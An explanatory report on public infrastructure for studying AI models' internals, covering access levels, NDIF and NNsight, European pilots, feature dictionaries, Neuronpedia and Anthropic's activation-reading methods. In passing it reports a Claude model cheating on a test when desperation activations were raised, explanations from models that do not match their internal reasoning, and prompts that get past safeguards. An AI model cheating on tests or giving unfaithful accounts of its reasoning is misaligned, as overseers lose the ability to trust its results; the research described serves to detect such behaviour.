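# Shared public infrastructure for inspecting the internals of AI models, and who gets access to it

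## What inspecting a model requires and who can do it

Shared public infrastructure for inspecting AI models means the services, datasets, standards, funding and access rules that let people outside an AI company study what happens inside a model. These models are mostly large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Anyone with an account can read what such a model writes, but far fewer people can read the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For the most capable models, known as frontier models, nearly all of those people work for the developer.

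An automatic training process adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it performs well, so its developers cannot simply look up why it gave a particular answer. Asking the model is unreliable, because the reasons that language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from those numbers. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, compares interpretability to an MRI scan and describes the hope that it will help engineers correct outdated facts in a model, remove dangerous knowledge and work out why some prompts get past the safeguards. Much of this has yet to be achieved, and the memo cites a 2025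 industry projection that a reliable understanding of models' internals could take five to ten years.

### One sentence through one model

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, receives the input "The truth is the". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, and each of its layers in turn uses the weights to update those lists. The numbers the model computes for this particular input are called activations. The last layer produces a score for every possible next word, and here "truth" has the highest score.

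To read a model's activations, a researcher has the software copy them at a chosen point, such as layer 16. The researcher can also change activations to see what effect this has, which is called an intervention. In one intervention, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three individual activations in layer 16 (neurons 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the last word of the sentence and let the remaining layers run as usual. This changed the model's answer to "lie".

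Gradients, the remaining kind of internals, measure how much an output would change if one number inside the model changed slightly. If *s* is the score for "truth" and *a* is one activation, the gradient is d*s*/d*a*, and a value of 2 means that raising *a* by 0.01 raises *s* by about 0.02. A single backward pass through the layers computes the gradient for every activation and weight, so a researcher can look for influential neurons without testing them one at a time.

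Interventions matter because reading activations alone shows only that two things occur together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to the state capital "Austin". They found that features for "Texas" appeared in between. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". One reviewer of the paper found the swap convincing because it showed that the features were more than correlations.

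A later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern with emotion concepts. According to Stanford's Luo Lab, the model began cheating on a test when the experimenters increased the activations for desperation. Both Claude models are closed, so nobody outside Anthropic could have run either experiment without the company's help.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper and colleagues sort access by how much an outsider can do with a model. Black-box access only lets a person choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as a few activations or the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further. They call access to documents, source code and training data "outside-the-box" and treat it as separate from this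 scale.

They also describe "de facto white-box access", in which an outsider can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of audit techniques, this arrangement permits everything that full white-box access does, including interpretability and fine-tuning, except taking the weights away. It is the most permissive form of structured access, the general name for letting outsiders run approved operations on a model without giving them its weights. If the comparison is right, a company's wish to keep its weights private is not in itself a reason to keep outsiders from the rest of the internals.

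Papers use access labels differently, so a claim of "white-box access" needs checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and tool records that a business holds when it runs another company's model. Such a business does not see the model's activations.

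### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone who can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download, has white-box access to it, largely without needing the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send prompts and receive answers through an API. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Few models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Outsiders who inspect an open-weight model can therefore usually only guess at the data and code used to train it.

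Outsiders can inspect open-weight models, but these lag behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on one capability index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

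Other measures give a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not published. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark more easily than to a private one, so the public benchmarks probably understate the gap a little.

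Even though the gap is only three or four months, outsiders cannot learn everything they need by waiting for open models and studying those. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their staff may be inspecting systems well ahead of anything on the chart. More importantly, models with the same score are still different models, so someone who wants to know whether a particular Claude model conceals something from its testers cannot find out by examining Kimi.

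### The parts an outsider needs

To inspect a large model, an outsider needs the weights or a service that holds them, computing power, software to read activations, published descriptions of features, permission, and people paid to keep all this working. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a fair test of how hard that is, because its developer has already provided access to the weights and most of the permission.

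TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, about 350 times as many as in the Llama model above. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the download at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and notes that being able to download a model is different from being able to run it. Only about 104 billion of the weights are used in any one step of the computation, but the chips have to hold all of them.

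vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup guide for a program that runs models, estimates that Kimi K3, the predecessor of the same size, needs at least 1,680 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors (GPUs). That means at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or sixteen older H200s spread over two linked machines. In November, the cloud company Spheron (2026) offered eight B300 chips for $53.92 an hour, or roughly $1,300 a day, at a "spot" rate, under which a provider can usually take the machines back. These figures cover only running the model to get answers. Computing gradients takes more memory because the software has to keep activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

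Even researchers who can afford the chips have to write code that finds the right activation in the right slice of the model, because a model this large is split across many processors. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote NNsight, a free program, partly to handle this. With NNsight, the same experiment that flips "truth" to "lie" takes three lines of code, and one extra setting sends it to NDIF, a service that keeps large open-weight models running for many researchers at once.

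A model's activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers per layer, so a researcher who can see them still has to work out what a given neuron does. Unless that researcher publishes the result, the next one has to start from nothing. Collections of described features, many of them made with small helper networks called sparse autoencoders, save that work, but each collection describes only one model.

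Models also change quickly, so paid staff are needed to keep inspection software working. K3.1 Pro followed K3 within about four months, and 问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another) with a different type. Software that looks for the old layers by name will fail or, worse, return the wrong numbers. Even running K3 in vLLM required a special build of the program. Doctoral students have little reason to spend a year on repairs like these, because they rarely lead to a publishable paper.

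### Who has them in late 2026

| | Closed frontier models | Large open-weight models | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | All internals of their employer's models; outputs of rivals' | All internals | More than any other group |
| Academics | Outputs | All internals, if they can run the model | Scarce for the largest models; some use shared services |
| Independent researchers | Outputs | All internals, if they can run the model | Whatever they can rent |
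| Government institutes | Outputs, and more where a developer agrees | All internals | Depends on the budget |
| Hired auditors | Outputs, and whatever the contract adds | All internals | Their own, or the developer's |

Academics and independent researchers gain most from open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this among the benefits of open release, since some interpretability work needs direct access to a model's parameters, which an ordinary API does not give. Yet researchers often don't study the stronger models open to them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, although open models with much higher scores were available by then. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure difficulties are the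 reason. They estimated that a laboratory with high-end chips could manage models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has forty times that many. The survey dates from 2024, and researchers may rely less on weak models now, but the largest open models have also grown much larger since then.

Government institutes and auditors may well have the money and skill to inspect a model, but the one they want to examine is usually a particular closed model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator called in after an incident, who can get further only if whoever holds the model cooperates. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third parties' access to internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. A contract can widen that access, as can a law in some places.

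### Other sciences as a comparison

Structural biologists, astronomers and particle physicists have faced a similar shortage, since they also depend on data and instruments that few universities could pay for alone. Over decades they built shared archives, telescopes that outsiders can apply to use, and laboratories whose permanent staff run the machines for visitors. They had to decide who gets scarce time, when researchers must hand over data and in what format, and who pays once the founding grant runs out. Anyone building the same things for AI models faces those decisions too, and the long records of these older fields show how some of them turned out.

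The main difference from astronomy, where observing a galaxy takes nothing from anyone, is that the object of study here is often a company's most valuable secret. Anyone who copies a closed model's weights has the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that even access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, potentially including its weights. A shared observatory for closed models would therefore need the consent of the companies that own them, which also have the most to lose from what an observer might find.

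## Services that run outside researchers' experiments on large models

Studying the largest open-weight models is cheaper and simpler when one team hosts them and runs the experiments that other researchers send in. The main service of this kind is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

The argument for building the service came from the survey in which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that researchers worked mostly on weak models. They also found that the median open model released in 2019 and 2020 had 2.7 times as many weights as the median model researchers studied. By 2024, the ratio had risen to 10.3.

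The survey took its papers from the reference list of one review article, and where a model had no MMLU score, the team estimated one from models of similar size. No newer count seems to exist, and NDIF's team still relied on the same 184 papers in *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract.

### What happens to a request

A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight on an ordinary laptop. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". The experiment runs this prompt together with the same sentence about the Colosseum. It replaces the layer 5 activations for "Louvre" with those from the end of the word "Colosseum". The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model answers "Rome". This technique, called activation patching, helps researchers find the layers and words at which a model holds particular information.

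In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight turns these lines of code into an intervention graph before running anything. The graph is a description of the experiment that a researcher can store as a file, share with colleagues or send to another computer.

The model itself is also a graph, *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*). The nodes in *A* are operations, such as a layer. The nodes in *V* are the values that go into and come out of those operations, and the edges in *E* connect the two. The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph, *C′* = (*V′*, *A′*, *E′*). Two sets of edges attach it to the model:

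- Getters, *G* ⊆ *V* × *A′*, take a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations.
- Setters, *S* ⊆ *V′* × *A*, take a value from the researcher's operations back to one of the model's.

In the Louvre experiment, a getter takes the output of layer 5 and a setter passes the altered version on to layer 6.

The combined graph must not have a cycle, because an operation in a cycle would need its own result before it could start. So if a getter reads value *v* and a setter feeds operation *a*, there must be no path through the model from *a* to *v*, or from the setter's value back to the getter's operation. A researcher can therefore read layer 5 and use the result to change layer 16, but not the reverse within one run, because layer 16's output depends on layer 5. The rule covers the getters and setters of a single edit, so another part of the experiment can still record what layer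 16 does after a change at layer 5.

To run the experiment on NDIF, the laptop needs only a "meta" copy of the model, which lists the shape of each block of weights but contains none of the weights. The request then goes through these steps:

1. A web server receives the graph and places it in the queue for the right model, which is already in memory.
2. The graph goes to every GPU that holds a slice of the model. They all wait until each has the complete graph.
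3. The model runs. Wherever the researcher's graph needs activations that lie across several GPUs, the software gathers the slices, carries out the researcher's operations on the whole, and splits the result up again.
4. One GPU puts the values that the researcher marked for saving into storage and notifies the laptop, which downloads them.

According to the 2026 guide to NNsight, the program now compiles the researcher's own Python code and runs it in a separate thread. The thread pauses whenever the code needs an activation and continues once the model has produced it. This lets researchers use ordinary Python conditions, for example to change a late layer only if an early one has produced a large value. The no-cycle rule is now a rule about order. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 freezes or fails, because layer 2 has already run. The guide also describes "sessions", which bundle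 several runs into one request so that the researcher waits in the queue only once.

In a further change in January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) made requests carry source code instead of bytecode, the half-compiled form that differs between Python versions. A laptop and the server can now use different versions of Python.

### Why strangers can share one copy of a model

In co-tenancy, several users' jobs share one loaded model. This saves a great deal of hardware, but one researcher's changes could spoil the next researcher's results.

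Anthropic's staff inspect large models on a remote cluster using Garçon, an internal system dating from 2021. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that Garçon lets a researcher attach arbitrary code to a model. This code could alter the model for the next user, so each user has to start a separate copy, which is expensive.

NDIF's published design avoided the problem by accepting only intervention graphs. The software attaches a graph's operations to the model for one run, without permanently changing the original. Users have no direct access to the shared weights and work with a "meta" copy instead. NDIF also checks permission through Hugging Face, the site that distributes most open models. Users must download the meta copy from there before they can send a request, and the model's developer decides who may download it.

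In that version, jobs waited in a queue and the model processed them one at a time, without reloading between jobs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B at once and found that the median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, while response times became less predictable. The team planned to process several users' prompts in a single pass, which should shorten the queue.

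The switch to compiled code weakens the original safety argument. A server that runs source code written by its users resembles Garçon more than the graph-based design did. Its safety depends on how well the operators confine that code, and no longer on the form of the request. Operators can solve this problem, since cloud companies run strangers' programs on shared machines every day.

### Speed compared with a private cluster and with Petals

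At universities, a researcher usually reserves part of a high-performance computing (HPC) cluster, loads the model and releases the hardware afterwards. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 example sentences both this way and on NDIF. They used Llama 3.1 and OPT, an older family of Meta models. Times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading, HPC | Loading, NDIF | One run, HPC | One run, NDIF |
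|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The paper concluded that running models remotely was faster for those with about 3 billion weights or more. Its figures show that the whole gain comes from loading, because the run itself took longer on NDIF at every size. The total time for one load and one run was already lower on NDIF at 1.3 billion weights, at about 1.0 seconds compared with 1.3 seconds without it.

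For researchers who already have the GPUs, NDIF saves time only over a small number of runs. With the 70-billion-weight Llama, it saves about 43 seconds at the start but loses 0.38 seconds on each run, so a private cluster is faster overall after about 114 runs, or sooner if other users are in NDIF's queue. The better reason to use NDIF is that most researchers who want to study a large model don't have the GPUs.

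Petals, an earlier system, runs models on a network of volunteers' computers. Each computer holds some of the model's layers, and a prompt passes from one computer to the next. Researchers' code never runs on the shared machines, so several researchers can safely use them at once. But for each intervention, activations have to travel to the researcher's own computer and back before the next layer can run.

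Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared private installations of Petals and NDIF on a single GPU, over a connection of about 60 megabytes a second. The two systems took a similar time to run a model normally. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it did the patching on the server running the model and sent back only the final measurement.

### What sharing saves

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. A common type of data-centre GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 11 of them just to hold the weights. According to Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, hardware and engineering shut out most academics once models reach about 100 billion weights, a quarter of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

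If 20 research groups each host a copy of the model, they need 220 GPUs in total, compared with 11 if they share one copy. Servers usually contain eight GPUs, so 320 and 16 are more realistic numbers, but the ratio stays the same.

One copy of a model shared by 20 groups suits short experiments much better than bulk processing. Much interpretability work consists of short runs with long pauses while the researcher looks at the results. If all 20 groups submitted a job at the same moment, and each job took the 2.4 seconds that NDIF needed for the 70-billion-weight Llama, the last group would wait under a minute. But a group that used the model for six hours would block the other 19 for that whole time.

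### The European pilot

NDIF's software is free, so other institutions can set up the same service on their own machines. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European version at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which ran on one server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. For the pilot, between May 12 and June 25, 2025, the team chose 16 researchers in seven countries from 29 applicants.

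The server held three models for most of that time. A 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 took five GPUs, an 8-billion-weight version took two, and GPT-2 small took the last one. GPT-2 small's 124 million weights fit into about a quarter of a gigabyte, but the software could not put two models on the same GPU, so nearly all of that GPU's memory went unused. The team also had to work out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

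Use grew during the pilot, from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. Participants rated the onboarding and ease of use 4.2 out of 5, and about half estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time. They complained about activation downloads that took up to 30 minutes, interrupted runs and models that froze. They asked for automatic retries and a way to switch models mid-session.

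Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants answered the feedback questions. There may have been only six respondents, since the reported results, such as 83.3%, 33% and "approximately half", are consistent with that number.

The participants mostly used GPT-2, whose small version runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-weight model. They used the 70-billion-weight model only occasionally. When they requested new models, they mainly asked for modern compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3, although some wanted larger ones too. This counts somewhat against the idea that researchers study small models only because they can't run big ones. Small models are also quicker to work with and have more earlier results to compare against. However, six weeks is a short time to change a research programme, and 70 billion weights is not very large by current standards.

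The team also tried to install the system on a university supercomputer in Erlangen with eight AMD GPUs. Most of the code needed only minor changes to run on AMD chips instead of Nvidia ones. The supercomputer's rules caused more trouble, because they assigned machines for fixed periods, while a shared model has to stay loaded all the time, and did not allow Docker, the packaging software NDIF depends on. Europe's existing public supercomputers therefore can't host such a service just by using their idle time.

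### Bulk work on a trillion-weight model

The 30-minute downloads suggest that this type of service is poorly suited to training sparse autoencoders, the small helper networks that break activations down into features. Training one requires activations for tens of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for smaller models and billions for the largest, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

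Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion weights that preceded the Kimi models in the previous section. The company ran 3 billion tokens through the model, roughly half as many as in the English Wikipedia. This would have taken about a year at 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed.

Its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (a program that runs a model for many users as fast as possible). The methods that make such programs fast also make activations hard to collect. SGLang joins text from unrelated requests into one long batch and cuts long documents into chunks, so the activations for one document can arrive in several pieces, mixed with those of others. It also splits the model across eight GPUs, and for much of the calculation each GPU has only part of a layer's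 result.

Because the model is split across GPUs, Goodfire reads activations just after the GPUs combine their results, when each GPU has the complete version. The software first copies the activations to a spare area of GPU memory so that the model can keep running. A second process moves them to the computer's main memory. A third separates the documents again, labels each activation with its token and writes everything to disk.

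The engineers saved more time by having the model read existing text, because a model can process all the words of a finished text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time. With this set-up, each group of eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second, and ten groups finished in six hours.

The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, for a single layer. Downloading it over the 60-megabyte-per-second connection from the Petals comparison would take more than six days, compared with six hours for the computation, so work on this scale has to happen near the machines running the model. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

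NNsight can already train small networks on the server and send back only the trained network, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for this. But participants in the European pilot still wanted built-in support for training feature dictionaries remotely. Capacity is a harder problem than software. Goodfire ran its job on 80 GPUs, for its own research. On a single group of eight GPUs, the job would have taken about 60 hours, and no one else could have used them during that time.

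### NDIF in 2026

In June 2026, NDIF's home page featured four models. It marked the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", which appears to mean ready for use. It marked Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which appears to mean that they have to load first. An April version of the page listed other models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and offered to load more on demand.

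NDIF's hardware limits which models it can run. It uses one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each, at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes and DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 at one byte per weight, so the H200s can hold either model but not both. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, so it could not run there.

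NDIF therefore lets researchers study models with up to several hundred billion weights without finding their own machines. But the largest models it features, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1, are old, dating from July 2024 and January 2025. Researchers who want to study the internals of a current open model at full size still have to find the machines themselves.

NDIF does not publish a count of active users. Its home pages mention more than 110 papers, over 1,200 members of its Discord forum and more than 100 universities and laboratories. The papers include work that used NNsight without the remote service, and forum members have not necessarily run an experiment. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) reports more than 600 research teams, but that figure covers the whole National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that supplies computing to many projects, including NDIF.

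The service is free. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, a researcher installs NNsight, registers for a key and can begin with a prepared notebook. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded machines are only for people in education and research who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone in the world may install the software on their own hardware, as the team in Ansbach did. NDIF also offers Workbench, a website where people who don't write code can run some experiments.

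### Closed models

NDIF serves only open-weight models, but its founders also had closed models in mind. Bau presented it as a middle way between publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, and offering only its outputs. He drew on Bucknall and Trager's 2023 report *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which examined AI researchers' methods and proposed interfaces that reveal more than commercial ones do. Bau's version would let researchers access activations and gradients, intervene in a model's computation and fine-tune the model. He imagined a network of hosts, some with safeguards against the copying of closed models' weights, and expected the same standards to be used later for safety audits.

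Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this technically feasible and have encouraged companies to adopt their interface. As of December 2026, no developer of closed models appears to offer it. NDIF describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as offering only black-box access. Anthropic's staff have had their own remote inspection system since Garçon, five years ago.

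## Feature dictionaries as published data

A feature dictionary converts a model's unlabelled activations into a short list of features with descriptions, such as the feature for online scams and fraudulent emails in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Making a dictionary takes far more computing power than using one, so a group that publishes its dictionary can save many others the work. How much work this saves depends on how long the dictionary stays useful.

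### How researchers make a dictionary

Most dictionaries rest on the hypothesis that a model's activations for any one word are roughly the sum of a few meaningful patterns, out of a very large stock of possible ones. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find those patterns. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with an encoder and a decoder:

- Encoder: *f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)
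- Decoder: *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Here *x* is the list of activations and *f* is a much longer list with one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. Each column of *W*₂ is the pattern for one feature. The decoder multiplies each pattern by its number in *f* and adds the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*.

The function σ sets small values to zero. Lieberum and colleagues used a version called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own threshold, learned during training. If the threshold is 0.5, a value of 0.8 stays at 0.8 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.

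Training reduces this loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. In the second, ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of nonzero features, and *λ* is the penalty for each one. Using one more feature therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than *λ*. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild *x* from thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than *x*.

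A published dictionary takes several more steps:

1. Researchers run text through the model and save the activations from one place in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE.
2. They train the SAE on those activations.
3. They run text through the model and the SAE together, and keep the passages that give each feature its highest values.
4. They show these passages to a language model and ask it what the passages have in common. Its answer becomes the feature's description.
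5. They score the description, for example by having another model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.
6. They publish the SAE's weights, the passages, the descriptions and the scores.

The descriptions are the least reliable part. Lin and Chanin point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that descriptions depend on the wording of the prompt, the data shown to the describing model and the length of its reasoning. They also note that writing descriptions with a frontier model is expensive and scoring them costs even more. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) identifies a problem with the scores. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models, and one with random weights has learned nothing, yet the scores do not distinguish it from a trained one. A high score is therefore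 evidence that a description fits the passages, but not that the model learned the concept.

### How large the files are

Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token at the end of each layer. For one layer, a dictionary of 131,072 features needs 8,192 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion, in the encoder and the same number in the decoder. Together, these roughly 2.1 billion parameters take up 4.3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The model has 80 layers, so dictionaries for all of them would have about 172 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself.

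The activations used for training take up far more space. For a billion tokens, at 8,192 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, they come to about 16 terabytes per layer, nearly 4,000 times the size of the finished dictionary. For 8 billion tokens, a common amount in Gemma Scope, the activations from all 80 layers would take up about 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes).

Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations at 32 bits, so those from a single place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 terabytes. They still found this worthwhile because, by their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again to reproduce them. Training one SAE without delays also required disks fast enough to read more than a gigabyte per second. Few university groups have this much storage next to their GPUs.

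### The public collections

Google DeepMind has made the two most complete public sets, both for its Gemma family of open-weight models.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights | Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion weights |
| Layers covered | All for the two smaller models, three for the largest | All, for both base and chat versions |
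| Activations stored | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The first set contains more than 30 million features, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many to overlap. Training it took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. A developer releasing such a set with every new model would need a noticeably larger training budget.

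The second set, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), includes transcoders as well as SAEs. Transcoders predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. They make it easier to trace how one feature leads to another, because they describe a step of the computation, whereas SAEs describe the activations at one point. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) released transcoders for the small model Llama 3.2 1B with their paper *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*.

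Other models have patchier coverage. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and experimenting with dictionaries, lists SAEs by Fudan University for Llama 3.1 8B, by Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B, by Alibaba for its own Qwen models, and by the researcher Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many cover only one layer. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin announced eight more dictionaries for Qwen and Olmo models, each for a single layer near the middle of the model. Some public dictionaries exist because a project had computing time left over. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, for example, covers three Gemma models and notes that the settings were not aggressively optimised.

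Researchers reuse these files. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a model's own components with published SAEs from Google DeepMind and Fudan, so the researchers did not have to train any. But they knew of no public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, two of the most studied open models.

The largest model named in Neuronpedia's list of dictionaries is Llama 3.3 70B, which is far smaller than leading open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

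### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 small. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), it began partly as a game in which players wrote descriptions of neurons. They contributed over 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Lin closed the game and concentrated on serving researchers, who could now look up features and change a model's activations through an API.

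In March 2025, Lin published Neuronpedia's code and data. The more than 4 terabytes of data covered 11 models, with over 60 million features, 50 million descriptions and 3 billion recorded activations. By October 2026, the site's home page listed more than 5 terabytes of data and 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately. It offered a search over more than 50 million features but didn't give a new total number of features.

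The list of models has therefore grown much faster than the data, probably in part because recent additions often cover a single layer and because the site now hosts tools other than dictionaries. Neuronpedia's five terabytes are less than a third of the size of the activations for one layer in the Llama example above. It can be this small because it keeps only selected passages and values for each feature, not the bulk data used in training.

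Anyone can download Neuronpedia's collection or run a private copy of the site. If Neuronpedia closed, a university could keep the data available as long as someone had made a recent copy.

### Dictionaries for closed models

Companies have built large dictionaries for their closed models and published only samples. Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to a summary by Feedbagel (2026). Its public catalogue shows 1,000 random features from each training run, or one in 34,000 for the largest dictionary, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. Anthropic's researchers still work on SAEs, which the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described in June as a valuable tool.

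Lieberum and colleagues mention work on proprietary models as one reason outsiders struggled to build on earlier SAE research. If Anthropic published a complete dictionary for a current Claude model, outsiders could read what kinds of features Anthropic had found, but they could do less with it than with one for Gemma. To see which features are active when Claude answers a particular question, they would also need Claude's activations. A dictionary for a closed model is most useful together with a service that lets outsiders run the model and apply the dictionary to it.

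### Methods that get out while the models stay in

In 2026, Anthropic developed two methods for reading Claude's activations and then released a version of each for open models. The first, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns activations into ordinary sentences.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into written explanations using three copies of the model. The first copy processes text as usual and supplies the activations. Researchers train the second to write an explanation of those activations, and the third to rebuild the activations from the explanation alone. Both are scored on how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, and "rabbit" appeared in the explanation as the planned rhyme before the model had written it.

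An explanation with a good score contains enough information to rebuild the activations, but individual statements in it can still be false. One explanation included the false statement that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation they explain.

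Anthropic released its training code and finished NLAs for several open models in May. Neuronpedia hosts two of them, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour for up to 16 tokens each, which adds up to about 1,900 tokens, or a few pages of text.

The second method, the Jacobian lens, followed in July. It produces a list of words that the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to write, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper, defines a matrix for each layer:

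*J* = E[∂*h*′/∂*h*]

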